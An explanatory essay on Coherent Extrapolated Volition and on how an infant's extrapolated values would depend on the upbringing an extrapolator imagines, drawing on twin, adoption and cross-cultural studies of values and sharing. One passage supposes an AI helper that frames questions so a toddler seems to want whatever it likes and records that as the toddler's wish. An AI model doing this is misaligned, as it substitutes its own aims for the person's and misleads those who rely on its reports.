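# How an infant's extrapolated volition depends on the upbringing assumed for it

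## What does it mean to extrapolate the volition of an infant?

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. Philosophers had developed similar ideas before the term existed. John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed ideal advisor theories, which roughly tie a person's good to what a fully informed version of that person would recommend. John Rawls and Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's general principles and particular judgements have been adjusted until they agree. The term itself comes from writing on artificial intelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a sufficiently powerful AI should act on whatever the extrapolated volitions of humankind agree on, a target usually called CEV.

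The proposal covers everyone alive, including infants, meaning children in their first year. The procedure can start from an adult's beliefs, loyalties and unfinished arguments, but an infant has little more than hunger, a liking for being held and a few familiar faces. To work out what the infant would want on any matter that adults disagree about, someone has to imagine it growing up in a particular family, language and school, and the answer may depend on which ones.

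### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky holds that there is a good sense in which Fred nonetheless wants box B, and he calls this sense "volition". His grounds are that Fred will be disappointed when he opens A and will predictably wish he had picked B, that Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along and only guessed it was A, and that he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

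Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account of the theory for a single person, gives a plainer example. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily.) Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice. The friend finds none in the refrigerator, sees lemonade and brings that. The friend has extrapolated the other person's volition a very short way, by imagining what they would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator. A volition can be extrapolated in three directions, which are more knowledge, exposure to more arguments, and better self-knowledge with some gain in self-control. All three start from the decision process that the person has now.

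Yudkowsky points out that nobody can read a volition directly off a person. The extrapolator, meaning whoever or whatever carries out the extrapolation, including the people who design it, has to define a procedure that takes in a description of Fred's mind and some facts Fred lacks, and outputs a construal of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky warns that calling such a procedure volition-extrapolating proves nothing about it. One could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and use the same label. This warning is relevant to babies because replacing a baby with some adult and asking the adult is also a procedure, and one would have to argue that the answer belongs to the baby.

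Extrapolation looks easy in the example of the boxes, so Yudkowsky gives Fred a harder question. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky adds that different Everett branches of Fred, the diverging histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics posits, would probably write different AIs. So extrapolation can have more than one result even for an adult with settled wants. Fred's present wishes still give some guidance, because he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

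### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky has three measures of how far an extrapolation can bear weight. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is the degree to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable or splits into several outcomes. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute.

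Muddle is self-contradiction. The person's volition is muddled if they would refuse the banana if they got it and complain indignantly if they didn't, even when both reactions are predictable.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are today, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious. At long distance, they would find the volition incomprehensible.

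Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should stop. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as a "dangerous" exception that society recognises. A baby cannot understand the argument, so the usual stopping point is missing. If distance is measured by how hard a view would be to explain to the present self, any view a baby might one day hold on marriage or punishment is at a long distance, including the views that every adult finds obvious.

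### The formula for humankind

CEV applies the idea to everyone at once. Yudkowsky defines it in a sentence he calls poetic, then explains each clause. CEV is our wish if we "knew more", as in the example of the boxes, and "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one. CEV is also our wish if we "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. He adds that extrapolating the wish to be better can narrow the spread or widen it, since a person who hasn't decided what kind of person to become will also be undecided about a great many other choices,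 with "everything depending on who you decide to be when you grow up".

For a baby, the most important clause is "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky says the model should not work out the person someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably live among other people, so an accurate extrapolation has to include them. He also wants the result to include what ideas and social pressures passing between people contribute to niceness. The procedure may still judge some of the ways ideas spread as not worth following, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He concedes that nobody could predict social interaction in detail, but he thinks it no harder than predicting one person. This is why he speaks of predictable extrapolations and of calculating the spread of possible outcomes.

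Elsewhere in the essay, he answers a reader who asked how this would work by describing the ideal that the procedure approximates. The ideal is to take a detailed model of a mind, insert new knowledge, have it think for a year, and see what its opinion would be "after growing up for fifty years".

For an adult, "farther" means continuing to grow up. The fifty years begin with a person who has a language, friends, a trade and grudges, and these strongly influence whose company the person would keep and which arguments they would hear out. The filter can also draw on any contempt the person already has for trash-talk television. A baby has no earlier growing up to continue and has chosen no company, so the clause has to supply the whole upbringing. The gloss doesn't specify who brings the baby up. It might be the present parents as they are, the present parents after their own extrapolation,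 or a society that has grown wiser in the meantime, and each would give the baby a different childhood.

The remaining clauses concern how the procedure handles its own results. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and leave options open where humanity's course is not yet predictable. It should also act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Coherence depends on how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one in 60%. The extrapolation should run as we would wish it to run. Yudkowsky explains that before working out what Fred's volition contains, the procedure should first determine which of his desires Fred would want it to count. The last clause stands for the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself. A baby has no view on which of its desires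 should count, so somebody else must decide that for the baby too.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later, shorter version of Yudkowsky's proposal. The AI does what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control, to whatever extent most of them would then predictably want the same things. This version no longer mentions growing up. The omission matters little for an adult, since considering all the arguments has much of the same effect. But growing up was the only condition that would make a baby able to use a fact or an argument. The page also describes CEV as an ideal target that is unsuitable for the first advanced AI anyone builds.

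Writers on AI still refer to CEV, often to explain where they disagree with it. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so that nothing can be checked until somebody has solved the whole extrapolation problem. It argues for minimum standards of honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor and does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the suggestion that moral disagreement comes down to misunderstanding, too little thought or unworthy impulses. Whether more knowledge and reflection would resolve such disagreement is a separate question.

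### Why infants are in, and what is in an infant

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the procedure extrapolates. For CEV, it is all living humans. An Arbital page gives four reasons for including people who have no power to vote, such as very young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom medicine could revive.

- Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems more like the behaviour of "a jerk" than ignoring those of powerless dead people.
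- They will be present in the future that the AI shapes, so it seems more considerate to let their wishes count in shaping it.
- Their relatives might take offence.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple. The word on the page is Schelling boundary, after the economist Thomas Schelling: a line that people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out.

The relatives' offence and the simple boundary would be reasons to include babies even if a baby had no volition to extrapolate. The other two reasons appeal to the wishes of powerless people, so they depend on the assumption that a baby has wishes. The case for leaving out other mammals, on the same page, is that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, and that the extrapolated volitions of humans will protect animals if they deserve it. Both points fit a baby fairly well, at least if nobody imagines the baby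 growing up. Babies are included because they are living people and have families who would object to leaving them out. That is a sensible political reason, but it doesn't help determine what a baby's extrapolated volition would be. The claim about the boundary is also weak. A reader commenting on the page objected that there are many plausible ways to assign weight, such as by present influence, to everyone who has ever lived, or to future generations, and that none of them stands out enough to end the argument.

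Yudkowsky addressed the problem of content in 2004, in response to a proposal that the AI give each individual their own extrapolated wish instead of using a collective one. He argued that infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, if extrapolated purely as individuals, might lack the moral and social complexity to want what most adults would call rescue. Too literal an individualism might "wrench infants off their course to becoming humans" and produce super-infants, with vastly greater powers, that had never become people of the familiar sort. He attributed the expectation that a baby will grow into a human being to the baby's genes and its parents, and held that nothing in the mind of a six-month-old corresponds to it.

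Yudkowsky cites no research for the claim, and as a claim about wishes it hardly needs any, since a six-month-old does not wish to become an adult. But he concedes a good deal by mentioning genes, because a baby's body and brain are already developing towards language, attachment and adulthood, whether or not the baby has any idea of this. A human future is imposed from outside if the extrapolation starts from the baby's wants, but it is the baby's own if the extrapolation starts from the whole organism and its tendency to grow. Even then, that tendency leads only to a human adult. It doesn't determine whether the adult will be a Catholic or an atheist, or will think that grown children owe their parents obedience, and these are the respects in which adults' volitions conflict.

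Yudkowsky was unsure what should happen to infants. He imagined a distant civilisation asking what was wrong with letting them go their own way, but he also suggested that they might be required to grow up first. He reached a firm conclusion on a narrower point, arguing that a collective procedure can later decide to hand control to individuals, while an individual procedure could never be changed back to a collective one and so would make the moral choice about infants in advance.

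On Arbital's account of extrapolated volition for a single person, what is right for someone to do is whatever results from extrapolating that person's mind as it is at one moment. A pill that made someone approve of murder would not make murder right, because it would only change what that person wanted. An adult's upbringing is already part of the mind being extrapolated, but a baby's is still to come. An imagined upbringing will change what the baby comes to approve of, as the pill does, so the account needs a way to distinguish the upbringing from the pill.

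### Trying to do without the growing up

One way to avoid choosing an upbringing would be to improve the baby's mind directly and skip childhood. Moret defends a similar approach in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He wants the extrapolation base to include every sentient being, including animals and possible digital minds. The AI would make a detailed model of each mind and give the model more knowledge and more time to think, leaving the real creature unchanged. Moret argues that if this works for human minds, it should work for simpler ones, because any sentient being at least wants good experiences and freedom from bad ones. He is writing about squirrels rather than babies, but his argument applies to babies too.

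This improvement does give the extrapolator something solid. A baby would not want to be in pain, and we can know that without assuming anything about its future schooling. The reasoning of the two boxes also works on small matters: a ten-month-old who wants a toy and crawls to the wrong cushion wants the right one. These cases are the baby's counterpart to Fred's view of paperclips. But Moret grants that the extrapolated preferences of squirrels might be weird and that nobody has any idea what they would look like. The improvement is also less neutral than it sounds. To have a view on obedience to parents, the improved baby needs a concept of obedience, some sense of what a parent is owed, and a feel for the consequences of refusing. Adults get these from the people around them, and they differ from place to place, so an extrapolator who installs them has made much the same choice as one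 who picks a family.

A related difficulty arises even with a child who can talk. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have described a very capable helper that tries to work out a toddler's goals and advance them. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may pursue something within a picture of the world that the helper can see makes no sense. The helper may also notice that it can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by setting up the questions in the right way. This last possibility is the troubling one, because the helper could produce an answer itself and sincerely record it as the toddler's wish. An extrapolator has even more room to do this with a baby. It imagines the whole childhood of the person who answers, so it doesn't need to slant the question.

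Fred had a guess about the boxes that extrapolation could correct. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", and Fred's current self already gives it a direction. A baby has no view on contested questions to correct, so the extrapolator must first model the baby growing into someone who has one.

### A model in two steps

Extrapolating an infant's volition takes two steps. First, development turns the infant, s, and an assumed upbringing, u, into an adult, G(s, u). Here s is the infant at the moment of extrapolation, with its genes, its brain and any differences of temperament that have already appeared, and u is the culture, family, schooling and events that the extrapolator imagines between infancy and adulthood. Second, idealisation gives the adult more knowledge, more time to think and better self-understanding, which yields a volition,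 E(G(s, u)).

Path dependence is the case where the same infant ends with different volitions under different upbringings:

E(G(s, u1)) ≠ E(G(s, u2))

Path dependence requires more than a difference between the two adults. The same child would speak different languages and probably hold different opinions if raised in Lagos or in Oslo, but the two resulting adults might still agree after enough knowledge and reflection. In that case, E would cancel the difference that G produced. E might equally preserve or enlarge the difference if each adult reflects carefully from a different starting point. Path dependence is therefore larger when upbringing changes adults more and when more of that change survives idealisation.

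The notation separates things that overlap. A six-month-old has already had six months of somebody's care, so s includes some upbringing. Children also influence how their parents treat them, so s and u are not independent. The phrase "had grown up farther together" belongs partly to both steps, since fifty more years among other people would involve both development and reflection.

Because of spread, the output for any one question is better treated as a probability than as a yes or no. Suppose an extrapolator could compute the chance that each of two infants, Ana and Ben, would agree that grown children owe their parents obedience, after growing up and after idealisation, under three upbringings. The figures are invented.

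| Chance of "yes" | Upbringing 1 | Upbringing 2 | Upbringing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Changing the upbringing (along a row) changes the probability of a yes by up to 0.6, while changing the infant (down a column) changes it by 0.1. Ben is more likely than Ana to say yes under every upbringing. But suppose the extrapolator has to guess yes or no, and the three upbringings are equally likely. It guesses right 55% of the time if it knows only which infant it has, and 75% of the time if it knows only the upbringing. Knowing the infant as well as the upbringing doesn't improve its guesses, because under each upbringing the best guess is the same for both children.

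Yudkowsky expects a whole population to be easier to extrapolate than a single person, and he imagines an approximate result that gives 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. That is reasonable where the uncertainty is separate for each person, because individual variations average out in a large population. The effect of an upbringing that the extrapolator assumes for everyone does not average out. Suppose there are a million infants, half like Ana and half like Ben. If the extrapolator assumes upbringing 1 for all of them, about 85% say yes, and if it assumes upbringing 3, about 25% do, yet both results would look precise.

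The extrapolation could assume the upbringing each child is likely to have, instead of the same upbringing for all. But an AI powerful enough to carry out the extrapolation would also change how children grow up, so it would have to forecast its own effects. Arbital raises the same obstacle to forecasting what later civilisations will think.

Yudkowsky's rule for high spread is that a young AI that meets too much of it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. The rule can only work on spread that the extrapolator has computed. Across all three upbringings, the numbers in Ana's row range from 0.2 to 0.8, so the rule applies. If the designers have settled on upbringing 1 beforehand, perhaps because it resembles their own, the procedure returns 0.8 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben, and it has very little reason to stop.

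## How far do culture, family and schooling change what a person comes to value?

In the invented figures for Ana and Ben, upbringing mattered much more than the infant. Whether that holds for real people depends on what one measures. Psychologists study several things that people call values, including personality traits such as sociability, broad priorities such as security or independence, allegiance to a religion or a party, and norms about fair shares. Upbringing affects some of these much more than others. Growing up with the neighbours would probably not change a person's sociability much, but growing up in another country could easily give them a different religion.

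Researchers study this mainly in two ways. Twin and adoption studies can separate the effects of genes from those of the home, but most cover only one country. Studies of children in different societies cover a wider range of upbringings, but they compare different children, so they can't show what any one child would have become if raised elsewhere.

### How twin and adoption studies divide the differences

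Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. They split the differences among people into a genetic part (A), a part due to the shared environment (C) and a part due to the non-shared environment (E). The shared environment is whatever makes children from the same family alike. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a study of South Korean twins aged two to nine, gives the parents' social position and style of child-rearing as examples. The non-shared environment is whatever happens to one child and not the other, such as an illness or a chance friendship. This part also includes measurement error.

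In the simplest version, the correlations between twins (0 for no resemblance, 1 for a perfect match) follow from these parts:

identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = ½A + C

A + C + E = 1

If identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.30, doubling the gap gives a heritability of 40%. The home the twins share would then account for 10% of the differences between people, and unshared experiences and measurement error for the remaining 50%. If the correlations were 0.85 and 0.80 instead, heritability would be 10% and the shared home would account for 75% of the differences.

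For an infant, the assumed upbringing, u, includes both C and E, because it covers the events of a childhood as well as the family. A small C is therefore weak evidence that upbringing matters little. It may only mean that siblings' lives differ in ways their parents don't control, and an extrapolator would have to make up those details too.

The equations also rest on assumptions that critics dispute. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a blog post, lists several effects that the simple model sets to zero. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the model overstates A. But if parents tend to resemble each other genetically, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the model understates A and overstates C.

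For infants, the most important thing the twin model omits is the interaction between genes and family. If a strict home made placid children devout and restless ones rebellious, identical twins would react alike and fraternal twins often wouldn't. The model would then count the effect as genetic, even though a more relaxed home would remove it.

Adoption studies separate the two influences differently, because an adopted child has one set of parents who supplied the genes and another who supplied the home. A researcher can fit an equation such as this one, in which each term records whether the person does the thing in question:

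child = a + b₁ × biological parent + b₂ × adoptive parent + b₃ × (biological parent × adoptive parent)

Here b₁ captures influences from before birth, including genes and the pregnancy, b₂ captures the adoptive home, and b₃ shows whether the effect of the home depends on what the child brought to it. Adoption studies also have weaknesses, because agencies screen adoptive parents, which leaves few very bad homes in the data, and may try to match children to families who resemble the biological parents.

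### Personality and broad priorities

Families seem to matter least for personality. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, describes work by Lindon Eaves and colleagues, who gave twins questionnaires on extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism, and a scale meant to detect socially desirable answers. They found a significant genetic component in all four measures and "no trace" of a shared environmental component. The study of South Korean twins cites similar results for altruism, empathy and social responsibility. By adulthood, genes account for about half of the differences between people in these traits, and most of the rest comes from experiences unique to each person.

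Twin researchers often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges values along two axes. One contrasts self-transcendence (concern for others) with self-enhancement (power and achievement), and the other contrasts openness to change with conservation (tradition, conformity and security). *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, the shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value. The range leaves out results that showed no significant genetic effect, and it is too wide to justify picking one number as the heritability of values.

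The pattern appears in children too. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, asked 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 about their values. They estimated heritabilities of 0.34 and 0.49 for the two axes, with individual experience and measurement error making up the rest. A study whose abstract appears in the blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017) also included parents, collecting self-ratings on eight core values from 399 twin pairs aged 7 to 11, 388 mothers and 249 fathers. Children resembled their parents mostly because they shared genes with them. Environmental influences that family members don't share were the largest source of differences.

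These findings are evidence against the idea that parents simply instill their priorities in their children. A child raised by the neighbours instead would probably end up with somewhat different priorities, since so much depends on individual experience, but knowing the neighbours' priorities wouldn't help much in predicting the difference. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and it remains even after an extrapolator has specified which family raises the child.

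None of these children were infants, however. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of Israeli twins at age seven. That is early compared with theories that say values form in adolescence, but the twins had already had seven years of upbringing.

Schwartz's axes also measure how much weight a person gives to tradition, but not which tradition. Two people who both put tradition first might disagree about whom a daughter may marry, what a widow inherits and which books are sacred. Even if genes completely determined how much a person valued tradition, upbringing would still supply most of that tradition's content.

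### Religious and political allegiance

Religion illustrates the difference between the strength of a value and its content. Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues concluded in 1999 that people acquire their religious affiliation mainly through culture, while genes moderately influence their religious attitudes and practices. Genes therefore help explain how often someone prays, but very little of whether that person is a Baptist or a Catholic.

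The influence of the home on religiousness also fades, as Laura Koenig and colleagues found in 2005. They asked adult male twins in Minnesota how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for about 12% of the differences in childhood and 44% in adulthood, while the shared home accounted for about 56% in childhood and 18% in adulthood. The childhood ratings are less reliable because they came from the men's memories, but the change is large. It would encourage anyone who hoped that growing up further reduces the influence of the family someone happened to be born into. But scales like these measure how much religion matters to someone, so a devout Muslim and a devout Lutheran can get the same score.

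John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing reported in 2005 that genes accounted for about half of the differences in American twins' overall position on political issues, and the shared home for about a tenth. For party identification, genes accounted for about 14% and the home for about 41%. Party loyalty seems to pass from parent to child much as religious affiliation does, while a general leaning to the left or right owes more to genes.

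Studying other relatives alongside twins can reveal influences that twins alone would hide. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* does this for two attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism combines deference to established authority with hostility to people who break conventions, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. Parents passed on authoritarianism partly through the environment they provided. They also tended to provide homes that encouraged whatever leaning the child had inherited from them. Both effects were negligible for social dominance. The researchers had expected genetic differences in authoritarianism to grow as twins reached adulthood. Instead, the influence of environments that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings grew, so the fading that Koenig found for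 religiousness isn't a general rule.

In *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014) compared the electoral turnout of a large sample of Swedish adoptees with that of their biological and adoptive parents. Adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. A parent's education was linked to a child's turnout even when the two were not genetically related.

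The adoptive home had a greater effect on children whose biological mothers didn't vote. In the table for Ana and Ben, changing the upbringing moved both infants by the same amount, but the Swedish result suggests that upbringing affects some real infants more than others, so an extrapolator couldn't measure path dependence on one infant and apply the answer to another.

Turnout shows only whether people vote, and a communist and a conservative can both vote regularly. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* (Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues, 2018) has the same limit. It studied German twin families and found that genetic differences accounted for up to almost half of the variation in political participation and political interest.

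### Lewontin's two plots of seed

All these percentages describe differences among people in a particular population, under the range of conditions found there. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1970 why they don't carry over to other conditions. In his example, two handfuls of seed come from one sack of genetically varied corn. One handful grows in a complete nutrient solution, and the other grows in a solution with half the nitrate and no zinc. Every plant in a plot gets the same treatment, so any difference in height within a plot must come from the seeds, and heritability in each plot is 100%. Yet the plants in the poor solution are much shorter on average, and this difference is entirely environmental, because both handfuls came from the same sack.

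The same thing can happen with Ana and Ben. If every child in their society gets upbringing 1, their chances of agreeing that grown children owe their parents obedience are 0.8 and 0.9. If every child gets upbringing 3, the chances are 0.2 and 0.3. In either society, the whole difference between them comes from the infants themselves, so a researcher there would find the view perfectly heritable. The researcher would not learn that switching between the two upbringings changes each child's chance by 0.6.

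High heritability might at least make large environmental effects unlikely. Suppose the environment accounts for half of the differences in some attitude within a country. Moving an average child by one standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) would then take an environment about 1.4 standard deviations above average, and only about 8% of children in the country have one that extreme.

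This is a fair argument about swapping one family for another in the same country, or about two countries that differ only in how much they have of the same things. It fails for anything that is uniform within a society but differs between societies. If every school in a country teaches the same creed, the creed explains none of the differences among its citizens, and a twin study there would estimate its effect as zero. Language, marriage law and the official version of history are often uniform in this way, and an extrapolator has to choose them when it imagines a childhood for an infant. Twin studies give some guidance on choosing between Swedish families, but none on choosing between Sweden and Senegal.

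### Sharing in different societies

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat at an apparatus, and an experimenter set out small food treats for each. One child could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither child got anything. Some pairs saw divisions that gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four, while other pairs saw the reverse. The experimenters also offered equal divisions of one treat each, to check whether children rejected unequal shares more often than equal ones.

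| Site | Setting | Children reject getting less | Children reject getting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Antigonish, a town of 4,000 | Yes, by age 4 to 6 | Yes |
| United States | Boston | Yes, by age 4 to 6 | Yes |
| Uganda | Villages near Fort Portal | Yes | Yes |
| India | Villages in Andhra Pradesh | Yes | No |
| Peru | Villages in San Pedro de Saño | Yes | No |
| Senegal | Dakar, a city of 3 million | Yes | No |
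| Mexico | A Maya village of about 500 people | Yes, by age 10 | No |

Children at every site gave up a treat to stop another child getting more. Only three groups came to give up a larger share because the other child had less, and they did so several years later. Blake and colleagues infer that culture has more influence on this second kind of fairness, which goes strongly against immediate self-interest. They suggest that Western children may feel earlier pressure to follow norms of equality. This doesn't obviously explain why Ugandan children were one of the three groups, but their schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Blake and colleagues call this contact a plausible explanation but leave open that the Ugandan children had other reasons.

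Children in all seven groups came to refuse one treat when another child would get four, even though refusing meant that neither child got any. This shared reaction may point to something that every infant would come to want, but its motive is unclear. Blake and colleagues suggest that it may be an early sense of fairness that children apply only to themselves, or that it may have little to do with fairness and serve to keep rivals from getting ahead. If it is rivalry, an idealised adult might well disown it.

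These results are limited evidence about adults. Blake and colleagues point out that children who accept a larger share at 12 may reject it later. They also tested no foragers, herders or small-scale gardeners, among whom adult norms vary most.

Two other studies tested adults as well as children from the same places. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) covered 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, including Los Angeles, Shuar communities in Ecuador and the Fijian island of Yasawa. When sharing meant giving something up, children in all six societies shared less as they approached middle childhood. After that the groups diverged, each moving towards the behaviour of its own adults. According to *Comparing children's sharing tendencies across diverse human societies* (Jarrett, 2013), the groups behaved alike until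 about age seven. When children gave up nothing by sharing, they shared more as they grew older, with little difference between societies.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) later investigated why the groups diverge, in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. They worked with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, from foragers to city dwellers. Each person chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while an absent, anonymous peer got the other. Before choosing, each watched a short video in which a local adult said that sharing was right and keeping both was wrong, that keeping both was right and sharing was wrong, or that both were fine.

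Among adults who had heard that sharing and not sharing were both fine, 54% of Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar and 20% of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. The researchers then asked adults in seven of the societies which of the two one-sided videos was more correct. People were more likely to have shared if they preferred the generous video, and also if others where they lived preferred it, regardless of their own preference. Children's sharing began to track that of local adults after about age 8 and did so reliably after about age 10.

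The videos also changed what children did. In the six societies where children saw all three versions, the generous video raised the odds of sharing roughly fourfold, and the selfish one cut them to a little over a third. Children's responses to the videos developed in much the same way in each society, so the researchers conclude that people everywhere develop a similar readiness to follow norms, and that this readiness leads to different behaviour where the norms differ.

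This universal is awkward for extrapolation. An infant in Boston and an infant in a Hadza camp probably share the disposition to learn what people around them consider right, and that disposition leads them to different values because the people around them differ. In the videos, a few sentences from an adult on a screen were enough to change what children chose, at least for one small decision, and an extrapolator would be imagining some eighteen years of such sentences.

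The studies share several weaknesses. Each tested different children at each age instead of following the same children as they grew. Eight societies are very few for linking a society's norms to its members' behaviour. A game with sweets and an anonymous partner may also tell us little about what someone thinks they owe a sister or a stranger. Still, other work points the same way. Callaghan (2018) reviewed the research on sharing and found that it begins early and at similar levels in very different cultures, while sharing that requires a sacrifice diverges around middle childhood. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* applies the method to a different norm. The researchers asked 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu whether they would give up something of their own to punish a selfish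 division between two other children. Children in all six countries did, so some dislike of selfishness towards others may be another value that cultures share.

### Identical twins who grew up in different countries

The most direct test of path dependence would be to raise the same infant twice, in different ways. Identical twins separated early come closest to this, and the best-known pair is Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr. They were born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Jewish father and a German Catholic mother, who separated when the boys were about six months old. Jack stayed with his father in Trinidad, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli navy. Oskar went to Germany with his mother, grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth.

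The brothers met briefly in 1954 and again in 1979, when they took part in psychologist Thomas Bouchard's study of separated twins at the University of Minnesota. Newspapers enthusiastically reported their similarities. Both had moustaches and wire-rimmed glasses, read magazines from back to front, kept rubber bands on their wrists and flushed the toilet before using it.

Bouchard's larger sample of twins fits the evidence on religion. He and his colleagues reported in 1990 that identical twins raised apart correlated at about 0.5 in how religious they were, roughly the same as identical twins raised together. By that measure, Jack and Oskar might have been equally devout while disagreeing on every point where Judaism and Catholicism differ.

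Nancy Segal and Yoon-Mi Hur described another pair in 2022. The sisters spent their first two years together in South Korea. Then one got lost, and a family in the United States later adopted her. When the researchers tested them in their forties, the sisters had similar personalities, self-esteem and job satisfaction. Their scores on an intelligence test differed by 16 points, possibly because the American sister had suffered several concussions. She also held more individualist values than her sister, who held more collectivist ones. The American sister had grown up in a stricter, more religious home with more conflict, so nobody can separate the effects of country and family in this pair alone.

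Jack and Oskar's opposite religious and national loyalties show that genes don't fix such loyalties. But one pair can't show how often twins diverge like this, how large the effect of upbringing usually is, or which part of the upbringing was responsible. The lists of shared habits are weaker evidence still, because nobody counted the habits the brothers didn't share or checked how many any two men of the same age would have in common. The brothers had also met 25 years before the researchers examined them.

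Calling Oskar "the Nazi twin" also exaggerates the contrast between the brothers. He was twelve when the war ended. The brothers were then boys with opposed loyalties, and the state Oskar was loyal to had just ceased to exist.

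## Do an infant's temperament and early preferences narrow the range?

Jack and Oskar grew up with opposed loyalties, but they shared their genes and their first six months. The sisters from South Korea, separated at two, had similar personalities in their forties. An infant evidently brings something of its own to its upbringing. If it brings enough, an extrapolator could rule out many possible adults, because no upbringing would turn this infant into them. Temperament, the early-appearing and fairly stable differences between children in reactivity, mood and self-control, may set such limits. Early preferences may too, since even newborns attend to some voices and smells more than others.

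### How researchers measure temperament

Alexander Thomas and Stella Chess, psychiatrists in New York, began following a group of infants in 1956. They asked parents to describe baths, feeds and meetings with strangers in detail, then rated each infant on nine dimensions, such as activity, regularity of sleep and hunger, and readiness to approach something new. They called about 40% of the infants easy (regular and cheerful), 10% difficult (irregular and intense), and 15% slow to warm up (wary of anything new until they had met it several times). About a third didn't fit any type.

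Jerome Kagan, a psychologist at Harvard, closely studied toddlers' wariness of unfamiliar people, objects and places, which he and Cynthia García Coll named behavioural inhibition. According to *The discrepancies in parent and teacher reports of children's behavioral inhibition*, very inhibited children typically react to novelty with a faster heartbeat, wider pupils and more of the stress hormone cortisol. Estimates of how many children are like this range from 10% to 20%.

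Mary Rothbart's model is broader, and much current infant research uses it. As *Examining a Common Method of Measuring Infant Fear* explains, she defined temperament as differences in reactivity and self-regulation that have a biological basis but respond to the environment. In infants these differences form three groups: negative emotionality (fear, anger and sadness), surgency (activity, smiling and eagerness to approach), and regulation, or orienting (how easily an infant settles and holds its attention). Researchers have found the same three groups in several cultures, so the groups, at least, don't seem to reflect only how American parents see their infants.

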